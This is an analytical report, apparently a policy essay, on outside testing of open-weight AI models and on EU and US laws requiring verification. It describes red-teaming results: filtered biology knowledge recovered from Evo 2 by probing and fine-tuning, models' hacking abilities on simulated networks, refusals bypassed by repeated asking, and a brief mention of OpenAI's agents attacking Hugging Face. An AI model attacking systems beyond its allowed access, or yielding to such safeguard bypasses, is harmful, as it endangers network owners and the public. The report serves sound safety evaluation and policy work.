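The hacking score that Stein-Perlman cites as rising from 5 to 100 per cent dates from 2024. Meta had published a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2, with several models' results. Google researchers on a project called Naptime repeated some of the tests but let the models reason at greater length, run code and use a debugger. On a second group of tests, the best score rose from 24 to 76 per cent. Even the higher scores don't show that the models were dangerous, because the tests are much simpler than a real attack.

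The Google team needed the test questions for this correction, which Meta had made public, but not anyone's weights. OpenAI's main tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology are private, so nobody can correct those results in the same way.

A second case is Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from genetic sequences instead of text. As a safeguard, its developers left data on dangerous pathogens out of its training so that the model would not be useful for working with them. In 2025, researchers from Scale, Princeton University, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety tested whether this had worked. Scale reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers and that people can recover it with common techniques. The team used fine-tuning and "probing", which means training a small program to read information from the model's internal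 calculations.

A test of the published Evo 2 that relied only on its normal output could have missed this knowledge, and the developers' protection was evidently weaker than the model's behaviour suggested. The filtering may still have made misuse harder, and producing a pathogen takes much more than recovering information about it.

The result also helps explain why OpenAI saw so little effect when it halved gpt-oss's biology data. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering withstands tampering better when developers remove an entire scientific field than when they remove a narrow topic. A model trained on nearly all of biology can apparently infer some of what is missing. A developer that lists filtering among its safeguards should therefore state how much it removed and what further training could restore.

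### Government tests of newer models

Outside tests can also supply results that the developer has not published. Z.AI released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with open weights on 16 June 2026. It reported no results on hacking benchmarks or on how well the model's safeguards worked. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, found that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at the time of its release.

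It also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But the model never refused on 10 longer tasks that required it to develop a working attack on a known software flaw. A developer that reported only the first result would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, since real attackers can describe their work as ordinary security research. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones.

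In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. It used 70 short tasks, ranging from work a non-expert could do to problems that need ten years' experience, and gave each model five attempts. It also used simulated company networks, which the models had to attack from start to finish. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

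GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones. It regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without a host's safeguards.

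Refusals hardly interfered with these tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Price is unlikely to stop an attacker either. UK AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Kimi K3 was stronger again. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. More importantly, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made ten runs would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

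The two institutes could have altered the models whose weights were public, but they mostly tested them as published. CAISI says it did not test any version with the safeguards removed. UK AISI did not try to optimise the open models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Their approach is closer to Google's tests of Gemma than to OpenAI's tests, in which it trained gpt-oss for harmful tasks. The institutes' scores are more credible than a developer's because neither body profits from a low result, but they are still only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

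Even careful testers can get different numbers for the same model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent in its own assessment. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. That 2.6-point difference is nearly a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment. Such tests can't support a developer's claim that its model is a point or two below a rival.

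### Scores that overstate what a model can do

Test results can also exaggerate a danger. The designers built a path into the simulated networks for the attacker to find. Nobody defends these networks, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Kimi K3's one complete attack might have failed on a real network after a few steps.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, in biology, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. OpenAI based its reassurance about gpt-oss's biological risk on the model's weakness at troubleshooting, but an attacker may now be able to get troubleshooting help from a newer model. As with OpenAI's own biology tests, though, a score above the experts' doesn't mean that a beginner using the model could do an expert's work.

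Developers sometimes overstate their models' general abilities. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months older. American testers at CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, so a mistake in running the model is unlikely. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with private questions that no model could have seen in training. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

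The table shows how many months each comparison put the two models behind the best closed ones.

| Comparison | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | no overall figure | about 2 |
| CAISI, all abilities | about 6 | about 8 |
| CAISI, hacking | about 4 | no figure |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 | 5 |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | nearly 7 | more than 7 |

Z.AI gave no overall figure, but it placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

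Exaggerated scores like these are mainly a problem for customers, but they can also distort a risk assessment. Suppose a company justifies publishing a new model by showing that it is no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and uses DeepSeek's own scores as the baseline. If those scores are too high, the new model adds more risk than the company reports. OpenAI avoided this mistake with gpt-oss by running the rival models itself.

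### How much the record can settle

Some of the errors outsiders have found are very large. Naptime raised one score twentyfold, and CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's position differed from DeepSeek's by about six months. The errors also tend to favour the developer by making a danger look smaller in a safety test, a safeguard look stronger, or a product look better to customers.

But these few cases don't show how often developers are wrong. They involve different companies and different kinds of claim, and researchers have more reason to publish a result that contradicts a developer's claim than one that confirms it. None of the cases showed that a developer had published the weights of a model above the developer's own danger threshold. Naptime showed that a test was too weak, and the Evo 2 study showed that a safeguard was too weak, but neither established that the model involved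 could cause serious harm.

Outsiders have confirmed some of OpenAI's assumptions about gpt-oss and have not refuted its conclusion. This is only slightly reassuring, because most of their tests could not have refuted it. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that there was a 25 per cent chance that, contrary to OpenAI's conclusion, gpt-oss met the High threshold for biological and similar weapons. If outsiders would have had a 10 per cent chance of exposing such an error by now, their failure to do so lowers that estimate only to about 23 per cent. If they would have had a 50 per cent chance, it falls to about 14 per cent. The 23 per cent figure is probably more accurate, since OpenAI itself says that few organisations outside the major AI companies can do large-scale malicious fine-tuning. A team that did succeed might also not publish the result, because it could help attackers.

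More testing of the same kind would not remove this limit. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." An independent team could still make OpenAI's conclusion much more credible. The team would give gpt-oss-120b and its open rivals the same harmful training, with as much computing power as OpenAI used, and then compare them on biology tests that none of the models had seen.

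## Laws and standards that require outside verification

OpenAI chose the outside reviewers for its gpt-oss study, and everyone else had to wait until the weights were public. A law could require an outside review before release and bar the developer from choosing the reviewer. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois does both for open-weight models.

Laws and standards differ in whether they cover open-weight models, whether someone outside the company must check its assessment, whether that check must come before release, and who chooses and pays the checker.

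### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes clear that the exemption does not cover models "with systemic risk". These are models that match the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

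The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), not from the Act itself. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by satisfying the European Commission in some other way. OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, but Meta declined. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, there was talk of dropping external evaluation from the Code, but the final version kept it.

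Under the Code, independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk before it goes on the market, in addition to the company's own tests. The company must give them enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

The Code requires tests to involve at least as much elicitation effort as the attackers the company is worried about would use. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company will distribute the model. For an open-weight model, this effectively requires a tampering evaluation, although the Code doesn't use that term. The tests Google describes in its Gemma reports would not meet this requirement.

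The company picks the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, but doesn't specify whether a fee creates such dependence. An evaluator with a single client would presumably fail the test, but one with twenty might pass, even though each client could hire a different evaluator.

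The Code is stricter about research after release. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, if one exists, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's published contract excerpts give the company a right to approve publication.

### When a company can do without an outside evaluator

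A company may go ahead without an outside evaluator if it has searched for a qualified one and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had recommended only one exception, a similar one that would apply after a four-week search.

The Code makes another exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and creates no materially different risk scenario. The reference model can be one already on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

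OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, so it could qualify. OpenAI could then reuse its comparison with o3 to argue that gpt-oss needed no outside evaluator, and nobody outside OpenAI would have to confirm that o3 was safe.

However, the exception also requires that no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk. Samwald and colleagues list a model's release strategy and how easily attackers can remove its guardrails among the sources of risk. On a natural reading, publishing the weights is such a difference, so a company can't use a hosted model to claim the exception for an open one. But the Code doesn't make this explicit, and a company could argue that only the benchmark scores matter.

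### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has no say in which experts the Commission appoints. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

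The Commission doesn't approve models before release. It evaluates a model when the company's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office its risk report by the time the model goes on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Thousands of people could download an open-weight model in that time.

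The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights its real power is the threat of a fine, which may make the developer more careful before release.

Using these powers also takes skilled staff. When the Code came out, the chairs who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The public has to rely on the Commission more than usual because companies only have to publish a summary of their reports, and don't have to publish even a summary for a "similarly safe" model.

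### Open models that are too small to count

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Each chip can do at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, which gives an upper limit of

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations.

This ceiling is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and less than a tenth of California's 10^26. Training at lower precision would raise the ceiling, but the actual total would fall short of it because chips never run at full speed for a whole training run. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it may count the computing power used to generate training data. Unless one of those EU provisions applied, neither law would have required a risk assessment for the open-weight release with the most thorough published one.

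For other models, training compute can be estimated with a rule of thumb of about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data.

| Model | Basis | Operations | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest | Meta's own figure | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Chip-hours, upper limit | 7.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
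| Gemma 3, largest | 27 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion active parameters, tokens unknown | Unknown | If above about 40 trillion tokens | If above about 400 trillion tokens |

The estimates for Gemma 3 and Muse Spark Open leave out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot to the totals. Even so, Muse Spark Open may well be covered by the law in Europe but not in California.

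The chairs worry instead that the EU's threshold will cover too many models. They wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold or using measures of ability instead. Measures of ability would be much better for open-weight models, because small models keep improving and a developer can distil a large model into a small one, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Only raising the threshold would exempt more of these models from outside checks.

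People who modify an open model may also escape a developer's duties under the EU's rules. Tse and colleagues note that they take on these duties only if their changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a cut-off of a third of the computation used to train the original model. The biology start-up that METR worried about could make gpt-oss more dangerous with far less computation than that.

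### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because it counts publishing a model's weights as a form of deployment. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and of how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that none were.

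SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties make it riskier for developers to invent results, as the auditors in Gujarat seem to have done. The law does much less to deter weak elicitation or the choice of a convenient baseline, since neither requires a false statement.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. They must be independent of the companies they assess, but no company has to hire one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to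 CIO Dive.

An early draft of SB 813 gave companies a reason to volunteer for certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Legislators removed this provision, so certification now mainly benefits a developer's reputation. Removing it also had an advantage, because the provision would have given companies a strong motive to look for the most lenient certifier.

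What a verifier checks also matters. Under an earlier version of SB 813, an audit could test either compliance with state law or the model itself against an advanced safety standard, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. A compliance audit under SB 53 would mostly show whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company that set its danger threshold too high could still pass.

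New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows SB 53. It relies on published frameworks and reports and does not require an outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further, providing for annual audits from 2028. A company that publishes a model's weights just after one audit may wait almost a year for the next, which can be too late for that model. But an auditor who returns every year and can read internal records could check things that no outsider can check now. For example, OpenAI says it pre-registered its thresholds for biological risk before testing gpt-oss. An auditor could confirm the date and see whether OpenAI later changed the thresholds.

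### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

All three main developers discussed here signed, including Meta, which had rejected the EU's Code. Using an external auditor also goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But an auditor who reviews internal controls may never test a model, and a signatory could break its promise without a legal penalty. No Chinese developer signed, although American companies often measure marginal risk against Chinese open-weight models.

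### A framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The most detailed proposal specifically for open-weight models is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It is voluntary, and three of its eight named contributors work at Z.AI, which develops such models.

The framework calls for lower capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. To set them, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could gain by fine-tuning it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then places the release in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights if modified versions would also be acceptably safe. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

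The framework bases the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only simplified tests. The framework also calls for adversarial fine-tuning before release and full access for auditors.

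Z.AI's recommendation of lower thresholds for its own kind of product is more credible because the company has little to gain from it. But the recommendation commits Z.AI to little, because the framework contains no numbers and leaves the threshold to "holistic judgment", much as OpenAI does.

The audit rule is less demanding for Z.AI. A model like GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the best closed models, would not trigger the third-party audit. Judged by marginal risk, this exemption makes sense only if attackers can get past the closed models' safeguards, and an open model half a year behind may still exceed an absolute danger threshold.

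Tse and colleagues take society's resilience into account and accept that the same model could be safe enough for one society and too dangerous for another. Since anyone in the world can download the weights, a cautious developer would have to set its threshold for the least prepared country. The framework omits this point and doesn't specify who should choose or pay the auditor.

### Objections to compulsory checks

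Outside verification can be expensive. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is about a tenth of the estimated cost of renting the chips to train gpt-oss-120b. The high cost also made METR depend on the company it was investigating, because OpenAI provided the access for free. The model METR used was from the same family as those involved in the attack. A small developer might not be able to afford even a much cheaper check.

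Lawmakers can spare small companies by limiting the duties to large ones, as California does. The EU's Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators. But a company with too little revenue to afford testing can still have a dangerous model. A public fund would help small developers pay for testing without exempting dangerous models.

There are also too few qualified auditors, but interface argues that compulsory assessment would attract more because they could count on having customers. This is plausible, and in the meantime the EU's exception for failed searches keeps the shortage from blocking every release. But the exception could become permanent if companies set conditions that few evaluators can meet, so the AI Office will need to examine why each search failed.

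Companies worry about leaks too. A company about to publish its model's weights still has to protect its trade secrets and any version trained to be harmful. Evaluators can work on the company's premises or hardware so that no copy leaves the company. The company could then monitor their work, but the Code forbids it from storing or analysing their test runs without permission. To give companies more confidence in sharing confidential details, interface also proposes accrediting evaluators under the AI Office's oversight.

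The objection that releases will move to other countries is harder to answer. A developer can publish weights from anywhere, and people in Europe can download them even if the developer did not intend the release for them. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to the models from people and companies based in the EU. If strict rules discouraged only the developers who test carefully, people would rely more on models that nobody had tested well.

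The usual reply is that large companies want access to the European and Californian markets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's Code may shape expectations worldwide. Z.AI's part in a framework that calls for full-access audits is a small sign that Chinese developers may accept similar norms. The most permissive country could still attract the riskiest releases, but a company that wants business customers in Europe can't easily ignore the Commission.

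### The four answers

| Instrument | Covers open weights? | Outside check required? | Before release? | Who chooses and pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes for signatories of the Code, with two exceptions | Yes, but the Commission may get the full report later | Developer chooses, payment not specified; the Commission chooses for its own evaluations |
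| California SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No, only disclosure of any outside role | Disclosure by the time of release | Developer, if it uses anyone |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, if the developer volunteers | No | No set time | Not specified; verifiers must be independent |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for the largest models | No | No outside check required | Developer, if it uses anyone |
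| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Yes, from 2028 | Annual, not tied to a release | Unclear |
| White House accord | Unclear | Promised, but not enforceable | Unclear | Unclear |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Yes, written for them | Recommended for models beyond the closed frontier | Yes | Not specified |
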